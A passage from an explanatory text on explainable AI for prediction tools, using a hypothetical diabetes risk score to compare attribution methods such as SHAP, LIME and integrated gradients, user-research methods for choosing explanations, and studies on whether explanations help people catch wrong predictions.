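| Feature interaction | The joint effect of several features | Names, values and joint attributions |
| Similar example | A case with similar features | Instance |
| Typical example | A representative case of one prediction | Instance |
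| Counterfactual example | A similar case with a different prediction | Two instances, with the differing values highlighted |
| Decision rules | If-then statements | Clauses |
| Decision tree | The same logic as a branching diagram | Clauses |
| Input | The user's data | Names and values |
| Output | The prediction, which a certainty score can accompany | Name and value |
| Performance | How accurate the model is overall | A value for the whole model |
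| Dataset | What the training data look like | Values summarised over many instances |

Jin and colleagues wanted each form to contain different underlying information, but they acknowledge that rules and trees contain much the same information. They kept both because different algorithms usually generate them and because users see rules as text and trees as diagrams.

After interviewing five participants, Jin and colleagues dropped a card that presented rules as a table, because people found it difficult to interpret. The table presumably contained the same clauses as the text version. Two explanations with the same elements therefore offer the same information, but people may not understand them equally well.

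Questions about performance and the dataset fit the five elements poorly. For example, an accuracy of 80% is a value, but it describes the model rather than any input or output. A designer who checked only for the five elements could forget to mention how often the tool is wrong.

Papers also differ in what they mean by a typical example. Jin and colleagues describe it as representative, but their formula selects the case with the highest probability of the given prediction. In the diabetes tool, this would be the patient with the highest risk on record, which is an extreme case. Lim and colleagues describe prototypes as median cases for each outcome, which is closer to what most people mean by "typical".

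### Getting the elements from opaque models

For opaque models, such as neural networks or combinations of hundreds of decision trees, the usual approach is to run the model on many altered inputs and derive the explanation from its outputs.

SHAP is a family of methods that calculate or estimate Shapley values. The order in which the patient's values replace the average person's made no difference to the diabetes score, but it matters in most models. It also matters for the tool's probability, which is not linear. Replacing the glucose level first raises the risk by 15 points, from 18% to 33%, while replacing it last raises the risk by 19 points, from 50% to 69%. SHAP averages the change over all 24 orders of the four features.

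Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the general formula for the Shapley value of feature i in a model with d features:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S is a set of features that already have the patient's values, and |S| is the number of features in it. v(S) is the model's output with those values, so the right-hand bracket is the change in output from adding feature i. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i.

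The number of sets doubles with each added feature. Four features give 16 sets and twenty give more than a million, which is roughly where Sarpong and Commey place the limit for exact calculation. KernelSHAP, which works with any kind of model, evaluates a sample of the sets and estimates the attributions by regression. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to calculate exact values quickly.

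LIME also produces attributions. It makes many altered copies of a case, obtains the model's prediction for each and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of this formula are the attributions. They describe the model only in the neighbourhood of the case, and somebody has to choose the setting that determines the neighbourhood's size.

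Anchors searches for a rule made up of clauses. Cases that satisfy the rule nearly always get the same prediction as the original case. For the diabetes patient, the rule might be "glucose at least 6.5, BMI at least 33 and exercise at most 1 hour". Everyone aged 34 or over who satisfies it is flagged, so if at least 95% of the sampled cases are that old, the rule holds at least 95% of the time. Jin and colleagues class rules as global explanations, but this rule explains a single prediction.

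Lim and colleagues recommend Anchors for how-to questions, but the definition of Anchors does not really support this use. The rule lists conditions that are sufficient to keep the flag, so breaking one of them may not remove it. If the patient exercised for 2 hours, she would no longer satisfy the rule, but her risk would still be 62%. A counterfactual search, which looks for a small change that alters the prediction, answers her question more directly.

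The simplest way to find similar instances is a nearest-neighbour search, which measures the distance between the current case and every stored case and returns the closest. Someone has to define the distance. Suppose one stored patient differs from the woman with the 69% risk mainly in being 66 instead of 60, and another is 61 but has a glucose level of 9.5 instead of 6.5. In raw units the second patient is closer, because a glucose difference of 3 is smaller than an age difference of 6. In the diabetes tool, however, 3 units of glucose add 2.4 points to the score, while 6 years of age add only 0.18. A developer would normally rescale the features to avoid this, and different scales can produce different neighbours.

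### Why two attributions of one prediction can disagree

Attribution methods can conflict even when each one works as designed, as the diabetes score shows. The table compares its Shapley attributions with those from two methods that use gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each input. The plain gradient of a linear score is its weights. Integrated gradients adds up the gradient along a straight path from a reference case to the actual one. The reference case here has a value of zero for every feature.

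| Feature | Gradient | Shapley value, compared with the average person | Integrated gradients, compared with all zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | +0.8 | +0.8 | +5.2 |
| BMI | +0.1 | +0.6 | +3.3 |
| Exercise | −0.3 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Age | +0.03 | +0.3 | +1.8 |

The methods give exercise opposite signs, and both are correct. One more hour of exercise would lower the patient's score by 0.3, while exercising two hours less than average has raised it by 0.6. Age outranks exercise in the last column only because that column compares the patient with someone whose age, BMI and blood glucose are all zero. No such person could exist, but Sarpong and Commey report that many gradient programs use zeros as the reference.

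The choice of reference can reduce a feature's attribution to zero. This happens to age when a 60-year-old patient is compared with an average 60-year-old. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) describes the same effect in neural networks, where a feature that is relevant under one reference can become irrelevant under another.

Changing the reference age in the diabetes score does not change the other three attributions. When features interact, however, changing one feature's reference value can change another feature's attribution. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. If both reference values are 0, each feature gets half the credit. If the first feature's reference value is 1 instead, the second feature gets all the credit, although its own reference value is still 0.

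Correlated features are another source of disagreement. When SHAP leaves out a feature, it can fill the gap with the population average or with the value expected given the patient's other features. Suppose that people with a BMI of 33 exercise for 2 hours a week on average, and that people who exercise for 1 hour have an average BMI of 29. Filling the gaps with expected values then changes the attributions from +0.6 each to +0.65 for BMI and +0.55 for exercise, while the total stays at 1.2. BMI's share rises because SHAP now attributes to it part of the effect of the low exercise that tends to accompany a high BMI.

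Practitioners regularly run into such conflicts. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They counted explanations as disagreeing when the top features, their order or their signs differed. Almost all thought the raw numbers could not be compared across methods. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another, and would have trusted the prediction only with the first explanation.

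Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on tabular, text and image data. For a neural network that classified criminal defendants by their risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants, meaning they tended to rank the features in opposite orders. Agreement also depended on whether the methods scored patches of an image or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on patches. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered inputs, had a correlation of 0.001 on single pixels.

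On the defendants' data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The diabetes table suggests that this is because the first pair measures the effect of a small change, while the second measures a contribution relative to a reference case.

These results have two interpretations. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models may be harder to explain correctly, so different methods produce different false explanations. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement between methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share the same reference and other settings. The diabetes example partly supports Sarpong and Commey, because its attributions conflict even though none contains an error. But LIME and KernelSHAP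 also rely on approximations, which can be wrong. A developer can distinguish conflicts caused by different settings from those caused by approximation errors only by first giving the methods the same settings and then checking what disagreement remains.

Few practitioners seem to have a principled way to choose between conflicting explanations. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses indicated either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or no idea how to resolve the conflict. The user's question is a better basis for choosing. A patient who wants to know why her risk is higher than that of other people her age needs a comparison with them. If she wants to know what another hour of exercise would do, she needs the gradient, which shows how her predicted risk changes with exercise.

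Disagreement between explanation methods may matter less to people who only want to know whether to act. Rahman (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed 14 doctors and nurses in Australian intensive care about a tool that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead. They saw the top three factors behind an alert according to two methods. In one scenario, one method's main factor was the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, and the other method missed it. The clinicians were not very concerned, provided that the alert was accurate, because they would examine the patient anyway. But every alert in the scenarios was correct, so the interviews don't show whether either explanation would have helped them spot a false alarm.

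## Finding out which goals a system's users have

Published lists of goals and questions cover many kinds of user, so a designer still has to find out which entries matter to her system's users. Asking them directly what explanations they want rarely works, because few people know what XAI methods can produce. Some researchers instead ask users what questions they would put to the system, and others have them choose from mock-ups of explanations.

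### A bank of questions

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, built the XAI Question Bank, a list of questions that people might ask about a machine-learning system. They worked backwards from the technology. They first sorted existing XAI methods by the form of explanation each produces, such as attributions, rules or examples. Then they worked out which questions each form could answer, drawing on Lim and Dey's intelligibility queries, and added three categories of descriptive information about the system. This gave nine categories. Four of them match queries in the list by Lim and colleagues: "why", "why not", "what if" and "how to be that", which is their "how to". The other five are:

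- Input: what data did the system learn from?
- Output: what does the system produce, and how should I use it?
- Performance: how reliable is it, and where does it go wrong?
- How: what is its overall logic?
- How to still be this: what could change without altering the prediction?

"Input" here means the training data, whereas for Lim and colleagues it means the facts of the case. The last category has no counterpart in their list. For example, the woman whom the diabetes tool put at 42%, just below the flag, might ask how much weight she could gain without being flagged. The answer is a little under 3.4 points of BMI.

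Liao and her co-authors then used the bank in interviews with 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM. Each participant picked an AI product whose users they knew well and listed the questions those users asked. The interviewer then showed them cards with the bank's categories and asked whether users had raised such questions, or might. If there was time, participants also sorted the cards by priority. Starting with the free list could reveal questions that the bank had missed.

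The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 (73%) fitted the nine categories. Another 22, such as a request for an article's summary, made sense only for a particular product. The remaining 24 revealed gaps in the bank. In these, users asked how the system would change over time, what its terms meant, why it used a certain feature and what other people's experience with it had been. The researchers added these questions to the bank, which now has 50.

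Designers often ranked questions about a particular prediction highest and repeatedly ranked performance lowest. They recalled only three "what if" and "how to" questions. Liao and colleagues are cautious about this count because users may not have seen such explanations, which few commercial products offered, and may start asking for them once they know they exist.

All of this evidence is second-hand, because it comes from designers at one company who reported what their users wanted. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) found only a few papers that had used the question bank to study users' needs empirically.

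### From questions to a design

Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, turned the bank into a procedure with four steps:

1. The designer agrees with users on what the AI will do, then asks what questions it would have to answer. For each question she also asks why they would ask it and what a good answer would look like.
2. She groups the questions into categories and decides which to prioritise, for example by counting them. Separately, she groups the reasons people gave and turns them into requirements for the design.
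3. Designers and engineers choose an XAI technique for each priority category. A mapping guide suggests candidates, such as SHAP or LIME for "why" questions.
4. The team builds a first version, checks it against the requirements from the second step and revises it.

In 2020 they tried this with a team building a system for a large hospital to predict each patient's risk of adverse events, such as an unplanned hospital stay. Nine doctors and research nurses took part in interviews of 45 to 60 minutes, which began with how they currently judged risk. The participants came up with 54 questions, between 3 and 12 each, and four categories of question became priorities.

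| Question | Participants who asked it | What the team decided to show |
|---|---|---|
| Why | 9 of 9 | The features that contributed most to the patient's risk |
| How to be that (a lower risk) | 6 of 9 | The features whose change would lower the predicted risk most |
| Input (training data) | 5 of 9 | Source, size, demographics and limitations of the data |
| Performance | 4 of 9 | The model's uncertainty about each prediction |

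The performance row shows a compromise. The clinicians wanted to know for which patients the system worked worse, and nobody had asked for a standard accuracy figure. The engineers could have written a general description of where the system performed poorly, but they doubted it would prove accurate, so the team settled for an uncertainty level beside each prediction. A clinician can use this to be careful with an individual patient, but not to identify the groups of patients for whom the system works worse.

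The team condensed participants' reasons for asking their questions into five requirements: the explanations should reveal something non-obvious about the patient, point to the most actionable next step, help decide whether the patient needs more attention, allow a check on the prediction's reliability, and increase confidence in using the system. Participants asked "why" for any of the first four reasons, so recording only the question would not have shown whether they wanted to treat the patient or check the software.

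The requirement for actionable steps also helped the designers find a mistake. Their first display for "how to" questions listed the features whose change would lower the predicted risk most, and by how much. But doctors couldn't change some of these features, such as past visits to the emergency department. The designers remembered a participant's warning that she couldn't be "calling everyone born in July".

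When the team checked its design against the interviews, it found that the algorithm was suggesting features that couldn't be changed. The engineers then barred it from suggesting them. With help from healthcare experts, the team linked many of the other features to something a clinician could do. For example, "pneumonia risk" came with information about the vaccine and a link for ordering it. The paper omits the final system and the last round of user research for proprietary reasons, so it offers no evidence that clinicians did better with the revised version.

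### Design patterns for clinicians

In *Human-Centered XAI*, Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021) designed explanations in three stages for a system that supports diagnosis in child health. They started with a domain analysis to establish what the work involves and what role explanations could play in it. Experienced paediatricians then helped them determine what the system should explain, and they turned the results into use cases and requirements. Finally, they drew up design patterns and tested them in another study with users.

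A design pattern describes a recurring problem and a solution that other designers can reuse. For the diabetes tool, the problem might be that a doctor can't tell whether the tool used a recent blood test. The solution would be to list the values the tool used, each with its date, next to the prediction. A hospital that later builds a tool for heart disease could start from this pattern instead of repeating all the interviews, although its clinicians would still have to confirm that they have the same problem.

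This approach takes more work than collecting questions, but the designer learns how clinicians reach a diagnosis before she asks what the software should explain. That makes it easier to see where in their work an explanation would be useful.

### Choosing from cards

The EUCA study by Jin and colleagues let 32 participants handle the explanations. The researchers recruited the participants, aged 19 to 73, in the Vancouver area through posters in places such as libraries and community centres. They prepared storyboards for the house, diabetes, car and bird tasks, with a scene for each explanation goal. In one scene of the bird task, for example, the participant writes a short statement in an exam on how to tell similar birds apart.

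The sessions had two rounds. In the first, participants saw the storyboards but no explanations. For each goal, the interviewer asked whether they would accept the AI's support, whether they needed an explanation and what it should contain. In the second round, the interviewer went through a set of cards, each showing one form of explanation with made-up content for the task. Participants then picked the cards that would meet a given goal, ranked them and explained their choice. They could also alter a card or sketch a new one.

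This produced 248 sets of choices. Feature attribution was the most common choice, appearing in 143 sets (58%), followed by similar examples (110) and decision trees (105). Participants tended to combine cards of the same family, such as several kinds of example, but the input card clustered with the examples rather than with the other background information. Some participants had put their own data beside the example cases to compare them.

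*Invisible Users* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2023) gives the counts for each goal. The table also lists the tasks in which each goal appeared. The researchers counted decision flow charts separately from decision trees, although a flow chart is a decision tree drawn in another way.

| Goal | Tasks | Sets of choices | Most frequent cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the outcome | House, diabetes | 22 | Counterfactual example 18, feature shape 13 |
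| Expected prediction | House, diabetes | 21 | Attribution 13, similar example 12 |
| Unexpected prediction | All four | 46 | Attribution 28, similar example 25 |
| Calibrate trust | House, diabetes, bird | 38 | Output 20, performance 20 |
| Detect bias | Diabetes, car | 20 | Attribution 12, performance 12 |
| Ensure safety | Car | 10 | Attribution 9, similar example 7 |
| Communicate | House, diabetes, car | 38 | Attribution 27, output 21 |
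| Weigh objectives | Diabetes, car | 11 | Attribution 8, input 7, performance 7 |
| Tell similar cases apart | Bird | 14 | Rules 12, counterfactual example 10 |
| Learn | Bird | 14 | Rules 12, flow chart 10 |
| Write a report | Bird | 14 | Rules 12, flow chart 7 |

Jin and colleagues advise against using this table as a lookup chart, with rules for learning and counterfactuals for improving an outcome, and describe the counts as a reference only. For the goals that involve verifying a prediction (trust, safety, bias and disagreement with the AI), they found "no definite patterns", because the choices depended on the goal, the task and personal preference. They do not extend this finding to every goal. In the 2023 paper, they report that explanation forms differ in the goals they suit, with attribution suiting many and counterfactual examples only a few.

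Participants chose rules in 12 of 14 sets for each of the last three goals, but all three goals appeared only in the bird task. The popularity of rules may therefore be due more to the bird task than to learning as a goal. Some participants said that a written description of a bird was more exact than a picture, which would be a reason to choose the rules card for any goal in that task.

There is stronger evidence that counterfactual examples suit a particular goal, which is improving the outcome. Participants with that goal chose them in 18 of 22 sets (82%), compared with 8 of 21 (38%) in the same two tasks when the prediction matched their expectations. The task can't explain that difference, although the numbers are small.

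Missing cards also distort the totals. Feature shape, a line showing how the prediction varies with one feature, had no card in the bird and car tasks, so its 57 selections out of 248 understate how often people picked it when it was available. The researchers have released the full data, so others can compare goals within one task and leave out the sets in which a card was missing.

### Mapping or prototyping

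The question bank and the cards reflect different views on where to start. With the bank, a team establishes what users need, then looks up a technique that provides it. Jin and colleagues argue that this order suits ordinary software better than AI, because designers can largely decide what ordinary software will do. An AI model may be unable to supply the explanation users asked for, or the data to train it may not exist. Jin and colleagues cite a clinical decision-support project in which working from users' requirements alone produced a design that nobody could build.

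They also object that a mapping guide has to confine users to a fixed set of questions to keep requests feasible, and that set may leave out what users need. They add that if users see the design only once it exists, the team will have put too much work into it to abandon it easily. Jin and colleagues therefore start with forms that existing algorithms can produce, and let users try them on paper before anyone writes code.

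These objections apply more to the 2020 question bank than to the 2021 process, in which engineers help choose the techniques, the team evaluates early designs, and the mapping guide is only a suggestion. The objection about fixed sets also applies to EUCA, which has twelve forms, compared with the bank's nine question categories. Participants could sketch their own cards, but people who have just seen a dozen finished cards will probably stay close to them.

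An explanation form can be technically feasible and popular in a card study but useless once it shows the model's own output, because designers fill paper cards with plausible content. A counterfactual card for the diabetes tool might suggest more exercise, when the real algorithm might suggest being younger. The hospital team discovered this kind of problem only when it looked at what its algorithm returned.

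A team can use both methods. Asking users for their questions first reveals their goal without steering them towards a particular chart, and showing them cards afterwards reveals which forms they can understand. EUCA's first round used this order. Users should then see real output for real cases before the team commits to a design.

### How the answers can mislead

People can choose an explanation that they don't understand. In the EUCA study, typical examples appeared in 94 sets of choices, but Jin and colleagues report that only seven participants explicitly understood what a typical example was. Participants contributed about eight sets each on average, so those seven would account for only about 54 of the 94 even if they picked the card every time. Most participants mistook the typical example for another similar example. Their choices show that they liked seeing other cases, but not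 that a typical case would help them do anything.

Asking designers to stand in for users can also lead to errors. The designers at IBM ranked performance low, but four of the nine clinicians in the hospital project asked about it, and EUCA's participants included it in 20 of 38 sets for calibrating trust. Although the comparison is rough because the products and users differed, it suggests that a team that asks only its own designers could leave out something users want.

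Laypeople also don't fully represent experts. Jin and colleagues had no domain experts in their study, so they chose tasks that needed only common sense. Some participants misread the card about the training data even after an explanation, whereas over half of the hospital's clinicians brought up the training data themselves. The clinicians worried that the model had learned from patients unlike their own. A designer who used EUCA's results to decide what to show doctors might hide information that these clinicians requested.

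Even a group of the right users can be unrepresentative. Four of the nine participants in the hospital study came from the technology company, not the hospital. One of the four, who had worked with AI extensively, asked 12 of the 54 questions, including why the developers had chosen this model. Ranking categories by the number of questions gives such a person more weight than a colleague who asked three. Counting how many people raised each category avoids this.

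Users' needs also change with experience. The designers Liao and colleagues interviewed associated questions about data and output with first using a system, and questions about single predictions with daily use. One said that as people come to trust a system, their questions go "from broad to ultra-specific". New needs can arise when the system changes, breaks down or produces an abnormal result.

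A single interview before launch mostly captures the needs of beginners. EUCA's participants had never used the four systems, which were fictional, so they had to guess what they would want later. If a hospital designed its diabetes tool from such interviews alone, doctors might get a long introduction to the training data, which they would read once, and too little on the individual patients they see every day. The designer has to ask again once people have used the tool.

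### A script for the diabetes tool

The script below is for interviewing a patient. It combines the prompts from the question-driven process with EUCA's cards, and adds checks on whether the patient understands what she has chosen. The interviewer needs a printout for the invented patient with the 69% risk, a list of the question bank's categories, and cards showing that patient's attributions, a counterfactual, a similar patient and the tool's accuracy. With a doctor, the interviewer would first ask how she assesses her patients.

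1. "How do you judge your own risk of diabetes at the moment, and what do you do about it?"
2. Show the printout with the 69% and the flag. "Imagine this is your result. What would you want to ask the tool?" Write down the questions in her own words, without offering any examples.
3. For each question: "Why would you ask that? What would you do once you knew? What would a good answer tell you?" The replies reveal the goal.
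4. "Suppose you had been sure that your risk was low. Would you ask anything else?"
5. Now show the categories from the question bank. "Would you ask any of these?" Record the answers separately from the questions she thought of herself.
6. Explain the cards one by one. Pick a goal she mentioned, such as losing the flag. "Which cards would help you with that? Put the most useful first. Is anything missing?"
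7. Leave only her chosen cards on the table. "This person exercises for one hour a week. Would three hours remove the flag?" It would not, because her risk would still be 55%. If she answers yes, note that she liked the cards but that they did not help her reach this goal.
8. Show a second printout on which the glucose level is 9.5 and the risk 96%, next to a laboratory report that gives 6.5. "Would you rely on this result?" See whether she notices the error, and which card she looks at first.
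9. Once she has used the tool for a month, repeat the second and third steps with her own latest result, and compare the new questions with the old ones.

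## Explanations for finding causes and checking a prediction

When a prediction surprises users, they usually want to know what produced it and whether to believe it. An explanation can answer the first question without answering the second. For example, a doctor may learn that a high BMI raised her patient's score and still not know whether the score is too high.

### Three ways to look for a cause

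Lim and colleagues describe three pathways that users can take to narrow down the causes of an output. They derive these pathways from theories of reasoning rather than from tests with users.

The first pathway is to inspect the inputs, which requires only their names and values. The user looks for a value that seems odd and forms a hypothesis about what went wrong. For example, a doctor who sees the incorrect glucose level of 9.5 in the interview script may suspect a typing error, expect a lower number on the laboratory report, and check the report. Lim and colleagues call this the hypothetico-deductive model, in which a person forms a hypothesis, works out what else would be true if it were correct, and checks.

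A list of inputs doesn't show which value is suspicious, so checking the list is slow when a system uses hundreds of inputs. But users can think of causes that no designer anticipated. In the EUCA interviews, Jin and colleagues found that participants used the input card to see whether the AI lacked an important fact. A chart of the AI's existing features can't show how much a missing one would matter. Lim and colleagues also mention TCAV, a method that lets users define their own concept and test whether it influences a model. For example, a dermatologist could collect pictures of moles with ragged edges and test whether raggedness affects a skin-cancer model, even though the model's inputs are only pixels.

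The second pathway is to read a "why" explanation. The user can compare how much each feature contributed, using attributions, or follow the deduction in a rule trace clause by clause. If she finds a clause in the trace that is false for the patient, the conclusion no longer follows. Attributions don't allow this check because they only show how much each value counted.

Attributions are quicker to scan than a long list of inputs, but they can draw attention away from an error. Suppose the patient's true glucose level is 9.5 and somebody typed 5.0. The tool gives her a risk of 40% instead of 96% and doesn't flag her. On a chart sorted by size, BMI and exercise come first with +0.6 each, and glucose comes third with −0.4. A doctor who checks only the longest bars will miss the wrong value, because the error shortened the glucose bar. Printing each value beside its bar would help.

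The third pathway is to contrast the fact (the system's actual result) with the foil (the result the user expected). This requires either attributions for both results or rule clauses that distinguish them. Lim and colleagues think a large difference in attributions can draw attention to a possible cause, though rules are better for deciding what to do.

### Why people ask for a contrast

Lim and colleagues follow Miller in distinguishing causal attribution from causal explanation. A causal attribution lists the factors that influenced an outcome. A causal explanation selects the few that matter for the question someone asked. The patient's four bars are an attribution, and she has to work out for herself which of them answers her question. (For the moment, "cause" means a cause of the tool's output. The causes of diabetes are a separate matter.)

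Miller concludes from the research that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, and that they rarely expect the complete cause. They pick one or two causes from a possibly endless number, and various biases influence their choice. He also reports that statistical generalisations are unsatisfying explanations without an underlying cause. For example, a patient told that "most people with your glucose level get a flag" would still want to know why.

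According to Lim and colleagues, people prefer contrastive explanations because anyone who finds a result surprising had expected a different one. The contrast also determines which cause is worth mentioning. Suppose the doctor wonders why the tool flagged this patient but not the similar 58-year-old woman from the records, who exercised for 4 hours a week. The table breaks down the patient's score twice, first relative to the average person and then relative to this woman.

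| Feature | Compared with the average person | Compared with the unflagged woman |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | +0.8 | +0.08 |
| BMI | +0.6 | +0.10 |
| Exercise | +0.6 | +0.90 |
| Age | +0.3 | +0.06 |
| Total | +2.3 | +1.14 |

Glucose contributes the most in the first comparison and almost nothing in the second, where exercise accounts for about four fifths of the difference. Both columns are correct, but a doctor asking the second question would identify the wrong cause if given the first column.

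### Which answers help people understand a system

*Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009), by Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami, reports a controlled experiment comparing different kinds of explanation. More than 200 participants saw examples of a system's behaviour with automatically generated explanations, which answered "why", "why not", "how to" or "what if" depending on the group. The researchers then tested how well participants understood the system.

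"Why" explanations led to better understanding and stronger feelings of trust. Participants who received "why not" explanations understood less but still performed adequately. Lim and colleagues (2019) summarise the result by calling these two types the most effective for understanding and trust.

If people want contrasts, as the theory holds, "why not" explanations should have done at least as well as "why" explanations. They may have done worse because participants were new to the system and had few expectations for a "why not" explanation to address. A doctor who has judged hundreds of patients herself would have more such expectations.

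The experiment also does not show whether explanations help people catch errors. Someone can understand how a system works and still miss its mistake in a particular case.

### Do explanations expose wrong predictions?

Researchers test whether explanations help people check a prediction by counting how often participants follow bad advice. The results are mostly disappointing. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested written explanations with two kinds of AI advice, one that combined several types of data into a single recommendation and one that kept the data types separate. A response counted as appropriate if the participant followed correct advice or overrode incorrect advice. Explanations raised the share of appropriate responses by 2.1 percentage points with the combined advice and by 3.8 points with the separate advice.

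The modest gain came from cases in which the AI was right. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against taking the gain as evidence that explanations helped participants tell good advice from bad.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly found that the type of explanation made no detectable difference to over-reliance when about 200 people assessed claims with an AI's help. Participants also reported using the explanations less often when the AI was wrong (48.1%) than when it was right (55.5%), even though they needed them more when it was wrong. Still, some caught errors by comparing an explanation with the evidence it described.

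*Show me the evidence* (2026) tested explanations for AI-supported fact-checking that extracted the relevant parts of the evidence and described how they contributed to the AI's verdict or its certainty. Participants who saw these explanations did not follow wrong advice more often than participants without explanations. This is an improvement on earlier fact-checking studies, in which smooth high-level summaries misled people, although avoiding harm is a modest standard. The paper adds that someone could also mislead people with this format by picking evidence selectively.

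The most encouraging result comes from a study of chatbots that analyse data. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that link a claim to the analysis steps and results behind it. Participants tended to rate incorrect claims as less accurate with citations than with the program code or no explanation. In a separate experiment, participants rated correct claims as more accurate with citations than with no explanation. The paper suggests that citations worked better than code for incorrect claims because they made the steps easier to access. However, participants only rated accuracy and did not make decisions that depended on it.

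*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed, with some studies finding that explanations increase reliance on an AI whether or not it is right, and others finding that they reduce over-reliance.

### The verifiability argument

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person check whether the AI's answer is correct. Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, which often doesn't help a person make that check.

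In their clearest example, an AI predicts that a maze has a way through, and the user has to decide whether this is true. Without an explanation, she must either trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the path, she can check it in a few seconds by following it with her finger. Checking a solution is much faster than finding one, as with many hard problems in computer science.

Verification can make even a poor AI useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies images with 80% accuracy and an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If she can always tell when the AI is right, she accepts those answers and classifies the rest herself. Her accuracy becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, higher than either achieves alone. Researchers call this complementary performance.

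The same form of explanation can let users check a prediction in one task but not in another. If an AI answers where Einstein was born and highlights the relevant sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, the user can verify the answer from that sentence alone. If it classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the user has to read the whole review to discover that the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible.

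Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. They judge that the explanation did not enable verification in 24 of them, most of which involved attributions. Of these 24, 21 did not find complementary performance. The other three did, but people performed as well with only the AI's recommendation and confidence score, so it is unclear whether the explanations produced it. The explanation enabled verification in the remaining five results, all of which found complementary performance.

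This match may be misleading, because Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations enabled verification, and the two groups also differ in their tasks. The five successes involve a maze and four kinds of question answering, while many of the failures involve predictions about people, such as their income or whether they will reoffend. The table therefore can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the task. An experiment that varies the explanation within one task is better evidence. The citation study did this, and its results fit the same pattern.

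If the argument is right, researchers should measure verification directly. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes doing this for language models by measuring whether a justification helps people distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. This differs from simulation, in which people predict what a model will do. A doctor who could predict every output of the diabetes tool might still not recognise which outputs were wrong.

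### When nobody can verify the answer

Sometimes an explanation can show that the AI's answer is right but not that it is wrong. If the AI says a maze can be solved and draws a path that runs through a wall, the user knows the path is wrong, but there may be another way through. Checking an answer can also take as much work as solving the problem. Suppose the AI has to say which of three exits is nearest and draws the shortest path to its choice. The user would still have to find the shortest paths to the other two. Fok and Weld expect that drawing all three would help, though they have not tested this.

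Predictions about the future are the hardest to check. Nobody can verify today whether a defendant will reoffend, and the outcome depends partly on chance. Two loan applicants with identical records may receive the same prediction, and then one repays and the other defaults. The lender could not have used any explanation of the prediction to tell them apart in advance.

Many decision-support systems make predictions of this kind, so by this argument explanations will rarely help their users catch errors. The exception is an explanation that exposes an obvious flaw. If a lung-cancer model highlights something outside the lung, the radiologist has reason to worry. Fok and Weld think such cases are uncommon, because a model can be wrong for a plausible reason. It can also be right for a bad reason, in which case the radiologist may reject a correct diagnosis. Even if she avoids that mistake,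 she has to examine the image from scratch, so she saves no time.

Users can still check some of what a risk score is based on. The table shows what a doctor could check in the diabetes tool.

| Possible fault | What she needs to see | Can she confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong input, such as a glucose level of 9.5 | The values | Yes, from the laboratory report |
| A missing fact, such as the patient's muscle mass | The names of all the inputs | Yes, but not how much it would change the risk |
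| A mistake in the calculation | The formula and the values | Yes, by doing the arithmetic |
| A risk that is too high for patients like this one | Outcomes for many similar patients | Not from this patient's explanation |

For a tool like this, a plain list of inputs may be more useful for detecting errors than a sophisticated attribution, because the doctor can check the list against independent information.

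### Mistaking the model's reasons for causes

The most common mistake with attributions is to read them as causes in the world. In the EUCA interviews, this mostly happened when participants wanted to improve their own result. Besides the woman who planned to change her diet and skip the gym, Jin and colleagues quote a participant who wanted to "target the biggest factors". Another would have focused on her blood sugar and ignored her calorie intake, although the two are related. Only a few participants asked for solid evidence that the changes would work.

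A single bar can suggest several claims that are easy to confuse. The patient with the 69% risk has an attribution of +0.6 for exercise, and she might conclude any of the following:

1. *The tool used her exercise.* This is true. Exercising less than average raised her score by 0.6.
2. *Each extra hour she enters would change her score by 0.6.* This is false. Sarpong and Commey report that published papers have made the same mistake. An extra hour lowers her score by 0.3.
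3. *If she really exercised for 4 hours a week, the tool would give her 48%.* This is true only if nothing else about her changes. If the exercise also reduced her BMI by 2 points and her glucose level by 0.3, the tool would give her 37%.
4. *Exercising more would make her less likely to develop diabetes.* The formula can't establish this. The evidence has to come from medicine, for example from trials that assign people to exercise programmes at random.

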